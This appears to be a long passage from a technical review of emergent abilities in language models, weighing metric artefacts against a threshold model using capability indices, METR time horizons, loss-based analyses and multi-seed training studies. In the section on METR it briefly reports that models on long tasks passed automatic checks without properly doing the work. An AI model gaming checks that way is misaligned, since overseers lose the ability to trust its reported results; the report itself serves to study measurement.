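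When the method used small models to predict which text mixtures would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model, it found no useful trend on three of the ten benchmarks: BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the questions being too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge.

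BoolQ and HellaSwag had low, flat information curves, which uniform difficulty cannot fully explain. A set of equally hard questions is very informative about models whose ability is close to that difficulty and uninformative about the rest, so its information curve should have a sharp peak. Low, flat curves point to weak discrimination, meaning a more able model is only slightly more likely to answer correctly. BoolQ also offers just two options, so guessing accounts for much of the score. The questions on both benchmarks are too noisy to show whether the liability is smooth.

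### One liability or several?

Abilities on most of the ten benchmarks were strongly correlated, with BoolQ the main exception. This suggests one number might describe a model well. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues start from what is effectively a threshold model, with a hidden score that can depend on several abilities instead of one. They compared six versions that differ in which abilities they allow, and the table shows four of them. The misfit column measures how badly a version reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better. The last column is the probability that a version ranks a right answer above a wrong one in held-out data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

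| Abilities allowed | Misfit | Prediction of unseen answers |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The version with one general ability does surprisingly well. Adding a part specific to each benchmark improves both columns, and only this version of the four does well on both. The version with six unrelated abilities predicts answers equally well but doesn't explain why models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at the others.

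The general ability also grew more consistently with model size than raw scores did. Hardy and colleagues estimated how much the effect of size varies between settings, such as different architectures, benchmarks and contributors. On a scale where 1 means size has the same effect everywhere, reliability was 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general ability. At 0.53, the variation between settings is almost as large as the average effect. The two figures come from different statistical models, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is very wide. One would expect such a gap if scores are a distorted measure of a steadier liability.

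Two findings complicate this. Some pairs of questions remained correlated after the researchers accounted for every ability in the statistical model, so those questions share causes that none of its six versions includes. Many of the 4,000 language models are also modified copies of a few originals, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

The benchmark-specific part of ability matters most for abrupt jumps. A specific ability could rise suddenly even if general ability rises smoothly, so performance on a single task could jump while the average over many tasks shows nothing unusual.

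### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most of the models in these studies were far smaller than the leading ones. For frontier models, the closest thing to a published liability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. It grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues and uses the same logistic fit, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

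GPT-4 scored 126 on the index in March 2023. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 166 by October 2026, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November.

Epoch AI has found one clear break in the trend. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record and compared how well each predicted the next six months. The best was a pair of straight lines, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates the slopes at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

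There is also a step between the two lines. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the new line starts at 137.3, while the old one is at about 132.6. The difference of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. The size of the step is uncertain because the capability of the first of those models, o1-mini, is known only to within a few points either way.

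Since then, the rise has been nearly linear. A line through the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 gives 167 for late October, which is about the level the leading models had reached by then.

The cause of the break is less clear. Reasoning models arrived alongside heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and more computing power used for each answer. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed a possible acceleration near April 2024, about five months before the first reasoning model. The April 2026 report found the same break in a mathematics index and in METR's time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts at a machine-learning program and no outside tools. WeirdML has only a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a break. Companies train models heavily on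 mathematics and programming because software can check the answers, and this training may explain why progress sped up there.

The index is plotted against release date, so the break does not contradict the straight lines that Truong and colleagues found against training compute. If many companies adopted a better training method at once, liability would rise at a given amount of compute, producing a step over time. The scoring of any one benchmark is unlikely to explain the break, because the index combines dozens of them.

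For the same reason, the index does not reliably show jumps on individual tasks. If scores on one benchmark rose suddenly, the fit would give that benchmark a steep slope and leave the capability scores almost unchanged. The index jumps only when scores on many benchmarks jump at the same time.

Frontier models, like the leaderboard models, differ in ways that a single score doesn't show. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 for software engineering. Alexander Barry of Epoch AI had found the same tendency in most generations of Claude models, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Four points represent three to four months of recent progress, which is small compared with the 40 points gained since GPT-4. A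 single liability therefore describes the long-run trend well but is a poor guide to the order of the leading models.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its measure of difficulty. It records how long skilled people take to finish each task, then fits a logistic curve to each AI model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log h − log t))),

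where t is the human time for the task. The model's *time horizon*, h, is the length of task that it completes half the time. This is the two-parameter item response formula with the difficulty fixed in advance at log t. The logarithm of the horizon plays the part of ability, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals corresponds to a liability that rises in a straight line.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Under the formula, this is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon as long as k stays the same. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so their ratio has stayed roughly constant. This is some of the best evidence that Falconer's assumption of equal spread holds for frontier models. If the noise had shrunk as models improved, the 80% horizon would have grown faster than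 the 50% horizon.

The trend in time horizons has also changed. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. By October 2026, its fit to models released since 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), or about sevenfold growth a year. METR first reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then revised it to roughly 12 hours after correcting an error in the fit.

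A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relationship was close to a straight line. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

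This can make a smooth liability look abrupt for reasons unrelated to exact match. A model whose ability rises steadily would spend a long time below 2 minutes, then pass quickly through the range up to 30 minutes and slow down again. The jump would come from the uneven spacing of the time scale. Fithian's curves correct for this spacing and predict the results of held-out attempts better than a straight line does.

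Measurement is less reliable for the longest tasks. On tasks of more than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes, because the model had passed the automatic check without properly doing the work. Such false successes raise the measured horizon of the most capable models, where a new break in the trend would appear.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential growth for some capabilities, with weaker results where success is hard to check. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none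 of them useful. This places the models below the threshold for designing evaluations, but a score of zero does not show how far below they are or whether the liability is rising.

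## Which jumps remain under a continuous metric?

On some tests, performance stays near chance over a long range of scale and then rises, even under a continuous metric, so scoring alone doesn't explain every abrupt jump. Several jumps did disappear when Schaeffer and colleagues used a continuous metric, and surveys still present this as the general pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes measures such as token-level probability as following a smooth, predictable power law.

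### Models compared at equal loss

The best-known exceptions come from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, in which Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by training loss instead of size. A small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one, so comparing two such models shows whether size has any effect besides lowering the loss.

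"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (Du et al., 2024) compares models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens with the same data, tokenizer and architecture. The models were tested throughout training on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. The three sizes scored about the same on each benchmark when their loss was equal, but usually not when their training compute was equal.

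Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the actual next token. Another 28 models, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, all remained close to chance on these four tests.

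Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Neither beat chance until the loss reached the same tipping point. They therefore proposed a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If performance is rescaled so that chance is 0, then

performance = f(loss) if loss < η, and 0 otherwise,

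where η is the tipping point and f rises as the loss falls. A scaling law converts this into a model size. If loss = floor + (N₀/N)^α for a fixed amount of training text, where the floor is the loss that even an unlimited model would have, the ability appears at

N = N₀ · (η − floor)^(−1/α).

With α = 0.3, a tipping point half as far above the floor requires a model ten times as large.

This definition describes a bend in the performance curve, since a model just past the tipping point is only slightly better than chance. The data also can't show that performance above η is exactly zero. Even with MMLU's 14,042 questions, a model that could answer 1% of them and guessed on the rest would be barely distinguishable from one that guessed on all of them.

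Other researchers have confirmed parts of the result. Wu and Lo (*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2024) and Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2024) each tested 56 models and found that MMLU performance still rises sharply under a Brier-type score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues place the rise between 10²² and 10²³ operations of training compute.

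*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) offers evidence that loss also matters in much simpler transformers, which predict sequences of numbers. Larger models learned to recall an earlier sequence after fewer training examples, but models of every size did so at about the same loss. The threshold was a loss of about 0.065 for resuming a sequence and just above 0.1 for continuing it once resumed.

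Du and colleagues point out that the figure of 2.2 is specific to one set of training data and one tokenizer. They tried continuous metrics on only two of the four benchmarks that showed a flat stretch, both multiple-choice exams. For GSM8K they report only exact match, so its flat stretch could still come from the scoring.

### When wrong answers gain probability too

A continuous metric can improve without any gain in ability. For example, suppose two models answer two-option questions on a subject they know nothing about. One always picks an option at random and gives it a 99% probability, while the other gives each option a 50% probability. The second model can score better even though it knows no more than the first.

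| | Always 99% sure | Always undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the right option | −2.31 | −0.69 |
| Average log-probability of the wrong option | −2.31 | −0.69 |
| Average margin between right and wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |

The wrong option gained as much as the correct one, and the undecided model has only become less overconfident. A plot of only the first row would show a large improvement.

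Wei and colleagues found this pattern on three multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. As Google's LaMDA models grew, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options rose together and diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. They explain this by saying that larger models assign fewer extreme probabilities. The smooth fall in loss before the jump was therefore weak evidence of hidden progress on these tasks.

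Log-probability can also rise because a model learns what kind of text comes next. If it learns that a letter usually follows the word "Answer", then A, B, C and D all become more likely. Du and colleagues discuss earlier work by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues, who found that the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of correct options fell smoothly on almost all of BIG-Bench. The perplexity of incorrect options also fell, and the two separated only near the end of training.

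The Brier score, where lower is better, has a similar weakness, because it can improve even if the model ignores the question. On a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that always puts 100% on A scores 1.5, and one that always puts 25% on each letter scores 0.75. On MMLU and C-Eval, the Brier score improved before the tipping point but was still no better than 0.75.

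Du and colleagues raise the same objection to the BIG-Bench results in which Schaeffer and colleagues had replaced jumps with smooth curves. They read those curves as showing that only the largest model beat chance, but this reading depends on their guess that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options. If the guess is right, most of the smooth progress came from models becoming less overconfident, and the ability itself still appeared late.

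The margin between the right option and the highest-scoring wrong one avoids these problems because it doesn't grow when all options gain equally. It is also the average liability for repeated answers to one question, so a test of the threshold model should track the margin instead of the right answer's log-probability.

### Jason Wei's counter-examples

In his essay on emergence, Wei argues that smooth curves on some tasks don't imply smooth curves on all tasks. His clearest example is a BIG-Bench task in which LaMDA models rewrite English in the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss on the correct transcription bends sharply at the scale where the models' answers start to improve. On a modified arithmetic task, the loss is only slightly smoother than the exact-match score.

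The phonetic example is hard to explain as a metric artefact, because the bend appears in loss, which is supposed to be smooth. But the example comes from a single model family whose training changed with size. Wei and colleagues report that LaMDA models with 1 to 29 billion parameters saw 132 to 142 billion tokens, the 69-billion model saw 292 billion, and the 137-billion model saw 674 billion. Error rates on the task were close to 100% up to about 27 billion parameters, so the bend comes roughly where the amount of text starts to grow. The extra text might have helped with phonetic symbols, which are probably rare in training data.

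Wei also shows tasks where scores rise sharply at the same scale under several metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU. This is weaker evidence because BLEU compares runs of up to four words with a reference text, so one wrong word can spoil several matches and errors still compound to some extent.

He answers two further objections. One is that jumps come from plotting model size on a logarithmic axis. He replotted GPT-3's arithmetic scores on an ordinary axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The three-digit addition scores show the same pattern. Accuracy rose by about 1 point per billion parameters between those sizes, and by 0.4 points per billion from 13 to 175 billion. Changing the axis changes which part of the curve looks steepest, but the flat stretch before the rise appears on both.

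The other objection is that enough intermediate models would reveal a smooth curve. Wei accepts that this may be true in theory, but replies that extending the flat part would still not predict the rise. This reply is about forecasting and leaves open whether the curve is smooth.

### Scores that fall before they rise

Wei's last examples are tasks on which performance declines over several model sizes and then rises sharply. A nonlinear metric can stretch or compress steady progress, but it can't turn it into a decline if better outputs never score lower. The outputs must therefore have become worse in some respect. These cases are a problem for the metric-artefact account, and equally for a threshold model in which liability always rises with scale.

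Wu and Lo found such declines hidden by flat overall benchmark scores. They rescaled the options' probabilities to sum to 1, then based their continuous metric on the squared difference between 1 and the correct option's probability. Under this metric, the jump disappeared on a Persian question-answering task but remained on MMLU and on an arithmetic task. They then sorted each benchmark's questions by how well the smaller models had done on them.

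Performance on the hardest questions got worse with scale before it improved, while performance on the easiest improved, got worse and then improved again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until both turned upwards, and the overall score then rose sharply. Zhao likewise warns that averaging easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold.

One of their hard questions asks which way heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 18% to the right answer and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but misses the negation can therefore do worse than one that guesses at random.

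Part of the pattern may come from a bias towards answering A. The right answer to that hard question is D. In the easy question that Wu and Lo print beside it, the right answer is A, and the average probabilities fall steadily from 44% for A to 9% for D. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that small models are strongly biased towards A, so sorting questions by small models' success would put many questions with the answer A among the easy ones. If the bias grew and then faded with scale, easy and hard questions would move in opposite directions even if no model had learned anything. Shuffling the options would show how much of the effect the bias explains.

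### An abrupt change in a very small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a jump during the training of a model with 3.6 million parameters. The model learned to write like Shakespeare, generating one character at a time, and they repeated the training with five seeds. The loss fell smoothly, but around epoch 250 the average length of the correctly spelled words the model wrote rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of its misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply.

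Hong and Hong treat their word statistics as continuous measures and see the change as a real reorganization of the model. But they count a word as correct only if it appears in the training text, which is exact match applied to words. The chances of getting each letter right multiply across a word, as they do across the digits of a sum, so both the metric-artefact account and the threshold model predict a smooth loss alongside an abrupt change in whole words.

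Their main statistic has a further problem. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each window, and divided the variance of the counts by the mean. This ratio began near 1 and ended below it, while the ratio for incorrect words moved the other way. They interpret the reversal as a shift from random to structured use of words. But if each word is independently correct with probability q, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. A rising share of correct words is therefore enough to produce the reversal, without any new structure.

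### Learning how to take the test

On MMLU, a model usually has to know the answer and produce the letter that stands for it. A small model might know some answers but be unable to match them to letters. Researchers can check this with the *cloze* format, where they leave out the list of options and compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. For a question about the Earth's core, the model is correct if it gives "iron" a higher probability than "basalt", "magma" and "quartz".

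In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested OLMo-7B-0424 in both formats during training. Its MMLU score with lettered options stayed at chance for about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already above chance. The same gap appears in finished models. Gu and colleagues report a cloze score of 37.7% for a Pythia model with nearly 7 billion parameters, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that no Pythia model beat chance with lettered options.

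However, the cloze format understates the ability of strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 69.0% on ARC-Challenge in cloze format and 93.7% with lettered options. Cloze curves are smoother partly because they start to rise earlier and partly because they level off where lettered scores keep climbing.

The point at which models master the lettered format seems to depend more on compute than on the amount of training text. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) cites a report that SmolLM2 passed chance on MMLU only after 6 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as OLMo needed. But SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion parameters and OLMo has 7 billion, so SmolLM2 used less than four times as much compute.

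Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the format can cause a jump. They rewrote ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which researchers normally score in cloze form, to use lettered options. Abrupt jumps appeared, and they remained under the Brier score. The questions tested the same knowledge as before, so the format must have caused the jumps.

Researchers briefly trained older models on multiple-choice questions from other tests. After 64,000 examples, performance on MMLU began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ training operations instead of 10²², which is about 17 times less compute. A straight-line fit of accuracy against log compute then explained 95% of the variation between models, up from 63%.

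The earlier start alone would account for much of that better fit. If models are evenly spaced along the axis and the first half of the curve is flat, a straight line explains only 80% of the variation, even without noise. If only the first fifth is flat, it explains 98%. In the threshold model, the extra training shifts the curve towards smaller models without necessarily making it more gradual.

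Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, treat format as one example of a broader idea from child psychology. A child may fail a task because of demands unrelated to the ability being tested, such as understanding the instructions. Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, measuring each of four abilities with an easier and a harder method. The harder method usually reduced performance more in smaller models, and this effect was statistically significant for three of the four abilities.

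Most of Hu and Frank's comparisons don't involve lettered options. In the closest one, models choose the more grammatical of two sentences by answering 1 or 2. The Pythia and OLMo models did hardly better than chance at any size, although they did better when Hu and Frank directly compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences.

Models also need format skills other than matching letters. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model could use facts in different kinds of question. The model could typically complete a sentence with a fact after 70,000 training steps, pick the fact from a list after 99,000, and answer negated multiple-choice questions after 868,000. A single liability per fact can explain this only if each format has its own threshold.

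Format learning doesn't explain everything that Du and colleagues found. Scores on RACE, a reading test, improved from the start, even though it also uses multiple-choice questions with worked examples. Du and colleagues attribute this to RACE being easier, since it supplies the passage each question is about. GSM8K isn't multiple-choice, yet fine-tuning makes its scores rise earlier too. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned on about 600,000 mathematics examples, which could teach mathematics as well as format. If difficulty alone sets the tipping point, it is also odd that four such different tests share it.

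### Where a deeper liability could be

A bend in a continuous metric counts against the claim that scoring alone caused the jump. It doesn't refute the threshold model, because a probability can be an S-shaped function of an underlying liability, such as the margin between the right answer and the alternatives. Steady growth in that margin can then produce a long flat stretch in the probability, followed by a jump.

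That explanation can't account for a flat stretch at 25% on a four-option test. If the three wrong options are equally likely, the probability of the right one is e^m / (e^m + 3), where m is its margin over each of them. This is 25% at m = 0, and raising m by only 0.5 lifts it to 35%. A steadily growing margin would therefore raise the probability right away, so on MMLU the liability can't simply be the margin.

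It could be the skill of connecting knowledge to letters. Let f be the share of questions on which a model makes that connection, and K its accuracy on them. If it otherwise guesses,

expected accuracy = f·K + (1 − f)·25%.

With K = 40%, accuracy is 25.75% when f is 5% and 38.5% when f is 90%. If f follows the threshold curve, accuracy and the average probability of the correct option can both stay near 25% and then rise together. None of these studies measures f, but the cloze results give independent evidence that knowledge can be present before a model can express it as a letter. Without such evidence, the liability-threshold model would be impossible to refute if the liability were moved one step deeper whenever a metric rises abruptly.

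Phonetic transcription has no letters to match, although a small model might fail to infer the task from two examples. Under the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues, the liability for such a task is minus the logarithm of the loss. Unless the extra training text or the format explains the bend, the liability itself started to rise faster, and a threshold can't explain why. With only one model of each size, we also can't tell whether every training run would have bent at the same point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), runs that differed only in random seed fell into two clusters even under a loss-based metric.

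## Do training runs divide into those that learn a skill and those that do not?

Wright judged an inbred strain by many guinea pigs. With small models, researchers can do the same by training a network many times with different seeds. If the threshold model applies to training runs, each run should end up either with a skill or without it, and the share of runs with the skill should rise gradually with scale.

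### Hundreds of runs at each size

Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues at Harvard tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, published at ICML in 2026. In their main experiment, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. A model that has learned a general procedure for adding should also be able to add the longer numbers. To make the task easier, the researchers had the models write their answers backwards and gave them hints marking the position of each digit.

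The team trained models from 200 random seeds at each size. They separately varied the number of layers and the number of *attention heads* per layer, each from 1 to 12. An attention head is the part of a transformer that carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

At many network sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high exact-match accuracy and one with low. As the networks grew, the most common result (the mode) jumped from the low cluster to the high one. The average over all runs and the share of runs scoring above 20%, which the team counted as successes, rose more gradually, except for a sudden change between two and three layers.

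Both can happen at once. In a hypothetical example, a run that learns the skill scores 90% and any other run scores 5%.

| Share of runs that learn the skill | Commonest score | Average score | Average liability relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 22% | −0.84 |
| 40% | 5% | 39% | −0.25 |
| 60% | 90% | 56% | +0.25 |
| 80% | 90% | 73% | +0.84 |

A laboratory that trained one model at each of these four sizes would see a single clean jump about 54% of the time, and chance would determine the size at which it appeared. About 39% of the time, the score would drop at least once as the models grew.

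In a summary for lay readers, the Harvard team write that "the switch isn't really sudden at all", referring to the share of runs that succeed. In the paper, they say that "the discontinuities are real", referring to each run. The same distinction appears in Falconer's model, between the incidence of a disease in a population and its presence in an individual.

The second task was counting upwards from one number to another. The team trained models from 250 seeds at each size on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on 60. They then looked for the seeds with the most abrupt and the straightest scaling curves, and found clear examples of both. But the same seed gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws. Both kinds of curve are possible, but extremes picked from 250 don't show what is typical.

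On the counting task, average accuracy also dipped before it rose as the team added heads to a four-layer network. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout, so the dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded. This suggests that some of the declines other researchers have seen in single runs may have occurred because larger models were less likely to learn the skill, even though those that learned it were better at it.

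### Relearning how to answer MMLU

Because training full language models from scratch 80 times would be very expensive, the Harvard team started from Alibaba's already trained Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

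With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to 0%. With 10%, the runs split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or more. Once the share exceeded 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher.

Since guessing gives 25% on a four-option test, a score of 0% means the model isn't producing valid answers. The runs therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned the format, and many of the "successful" ones may have had little of the knowledge being tested. This fits the evidence that learning the lettered format causes at least part of the jump on MMLU.

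The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 25% or more in every run with only 10% MMLU questions. Its larger size may have raised its liability, but it also went through its training data five times, compared with twice for the smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size.

### Two clusters under a continuous metric

Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters on the addition task, so the team also scored those runs by loss, taking the highest token loss in each answer and averaging over answers. The clusters remained, and they also remained on MMLU when the team measured the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers.

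For the MMLU runs with the 10% mixture, the team applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. The test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001), but it doesn't establish that there are exactly two. The runs with 5% MMLU questions almost all had accuracies near zero, yet their losses formed extra clusters. A yes-or-no outcome can't distinguish these clusters, so the threshold model would need further thresholds to describe them.

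The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs, by contrast, had a single smooth peak. The failing runs had therefore not simply learned everything less well. Someone watching only the training loss would have had no sign that the runs differed so much on MMLU.

A continuous score can form two clusters even when the underlying liability has one peak. If the margin between the right option and its only rival varies across runs in a single bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, about two thirds of the runs will give the right option a probability below 10% or above 90%. Loss distorts the shape of the distribution less because it keeps growing as a failing run gets worse, so clusters in loss are better evidence that the runs really divide into two groups.

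Even if training runs did divide into separate groups by loss, this wouldn't contradict Falconer's model, because loss measures the result of training, while liability represents the causes of that result. Similarly, if doctors measured the stomach outlets of all infants, those with pyloric stenosis might form a separate cluster.

### When failure is another rule

The division between runs means something different in the team's experiments on English grammar. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. A model should turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

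The questions in the training data fitted both rules. The data also contained statements that the model only had to copy, and the team varied how many of these had a nested structure, which favours the correct rule. When nested statements reached 10%, average accuracy on examples that distinguish the two rules jumped from near zero to about 80%. Some runs stayed at 0%, while others scored between 80% and 100%. Incidence, the share of runs that learned the correct rule, therefore rose steeply, and testing whether it rose continuously would require closely spaced mixtures below 10%.

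Unexpectedly, the six-layer models followed a rule more consistently than the three-layer models, but in some runs it was the wrong rule. With 90% nested sentences, the three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%. The six-layer models formed two clusters, with most runs at 100% and some at 0%.

A run that scores 0% has still learned something, so "having the skill or lacking it" is a poor description of how runs differ. The threshold model still works for the six-layer runs if the liability is the advantage of the correct rule over its rival and the threshold is zero. The three-layer runs have no yes-or-no outcome to explain, because almost all of them mix the two rules.

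### A liability that belongs to the set-up

The population consists of separately trained models that share an architecture, data and training procedure but differ in their random seed. The shared factors set the average liability, and the seed moves each model above or below it.

An incidence of 60% among runs therefore means that 60% of the finished models succeed almost always and the rest almost never, not that each model succeeds 60% of the time. Developers can usefully ask how likely the same set-up is to produce the skill again, but that likelihood isn't a property of a finished model's weights.

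The Harvard team infer the incidence from the outcomes of many runs, as Falconer did with families. They don't measure a quantity that builds up inside each run and predicts whether that run will succeed, so "liability" is only a convenient summary of the incidences.

### Does success start at a minimum size?

At the smallest sizes, none of the runs learned to add longer numbers. A cluster of successful runs then appeared suddenly, at three layers in one series and at two heads in the other. To locate this point, the Harvard team measured the Wasserstein distance between each size's distribution of results and that of the largest size, which is roughly how far the results in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. The distance fell sharply at three layers and at two heads, and shrank slowly while the most common result was jumping.

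They interpret the sharp fall as marking the *minimum capacity* for the skill. On this view, emergence at a large scale can mislead because a much smaller network could already learn the skill, even though most runs at the smaller size don't.

The first successful runs were far better than the failures, which is consistent with the threshold model. If the outcome is discrete, even the first few successes should be complete. The problem for the model is that the number of successes rose suddenly. A smoothly rising liability should produce one success in thousands of runs, then one in hundreds, then one in ten.

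An experiment with 200 seeds can't detect most of that sequence. Zero successes in 200 runs is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any incidence up to about 1.5%. At 1.5%, the average liability is 2.2 standard deviations below the threshold, and a gain of 1.2 standard deviations would raise incidence to 16%.

The steps between the smallest networks are also large. Going from two layers to three increases the number of parameters by half, and going from one head to two roughly quadruples the parameters in each layer, because the team widened the whole network as they added heads. Detecting an incidence of 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs. Each addition run takes up to six hours, so 3,000 of them would take a single graphics processor up to about two years.

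The counting results make a real minimum more plausible. One-layer models of every width the team tried failed on the longer sequences, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. A procedure that needs two steps in sequence may be impossible for a network with one layer, whatever its weights. Incidence would then be exactly zero, just as no amount of inherited risk can give a man ovarian cancer. The threshold model would apply only to networks above the minimum.

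The exact minimum for addition is less certain. The main text puts it at three layers, but an appendix lists two-layer models among those with the clearest division into two clusters. These statements conflict if two-layer models never succeed.

### Attention patterns that some runs find early

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a language model when it learns a skill. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds of each. Each run had 154 saved checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

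The tests covered four simple skills: copying a string, repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. Each test was a single prompt, and a model passed if it assigned the highest probability to the correct next token.

Some of the smaller models never passed the copying prompt, but at 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size did. With only ten runs, the true share that pass at those sizes could be as low as 72% by Wilson's formula. Runs of the same size first passed at widely different points in training, and larger models passed earlier on average.

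The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. Baherwani and colleagues present this as a jump under a continuous metric, but the margin between the right token and the other tokens could have been growing while that probability was still very low.

To find the cause of the jump, they compared the checkpoints just before and just after it. For each attention head, they recorded how much weight the later model gave to each earlier position in the prompt. They then inserted that attention pattern into the earlier model and left everything else unchanged. After discarding heads that increasingly attended to the first token, they kept the 16 heads whose patterns raised the probability of the right answer the most.

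Inserting these patterns together recovered most of the improvement, but no single head was enough. Copying required one head to attend to the previous token and another to find the token to copy.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since changing the attention patterns changed the answer. But it doesn't show that attention was the only obstacle throughout training, because the earlier checkpoint is typically only 1,000 steps older and may already have contained everything else it needed. The team also chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, which would tend to exaggerate it.

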